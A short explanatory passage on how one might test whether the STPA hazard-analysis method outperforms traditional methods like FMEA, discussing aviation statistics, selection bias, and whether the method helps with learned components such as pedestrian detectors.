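In aviation, this would be very hard to test. Suppose aircraft analyzed with traditional methods have one serious accident per million flights, and STPA would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting this by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 45 million flights from each group of aircraft. They would also have to allow for the possibility that companies willing to try a new method are more careful in other ways. It would be easier to count less serious events, such as unexpected engine shutdowns or software changes that manufacturers make for safety reasons after an aircraft enters service.

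The comparisons also don't show whether STPA has the same advantage when a component is learned. In the FAA survey, 87% of participants thought STPA could do more than current practice for technologies such as increasing autonomy. But the engine control flaws they found were in logic that people had designed, and an engineer could trace how a fast movement of the thrust levers led to a shutdown. With a learned pedestrian detector, STPA might be no better than FMEA at explaining why the detector missed someone. Researchers could test this by having several teams per method analyze the same car, then checking the hazards they listed against the problems that appeared in later driving.
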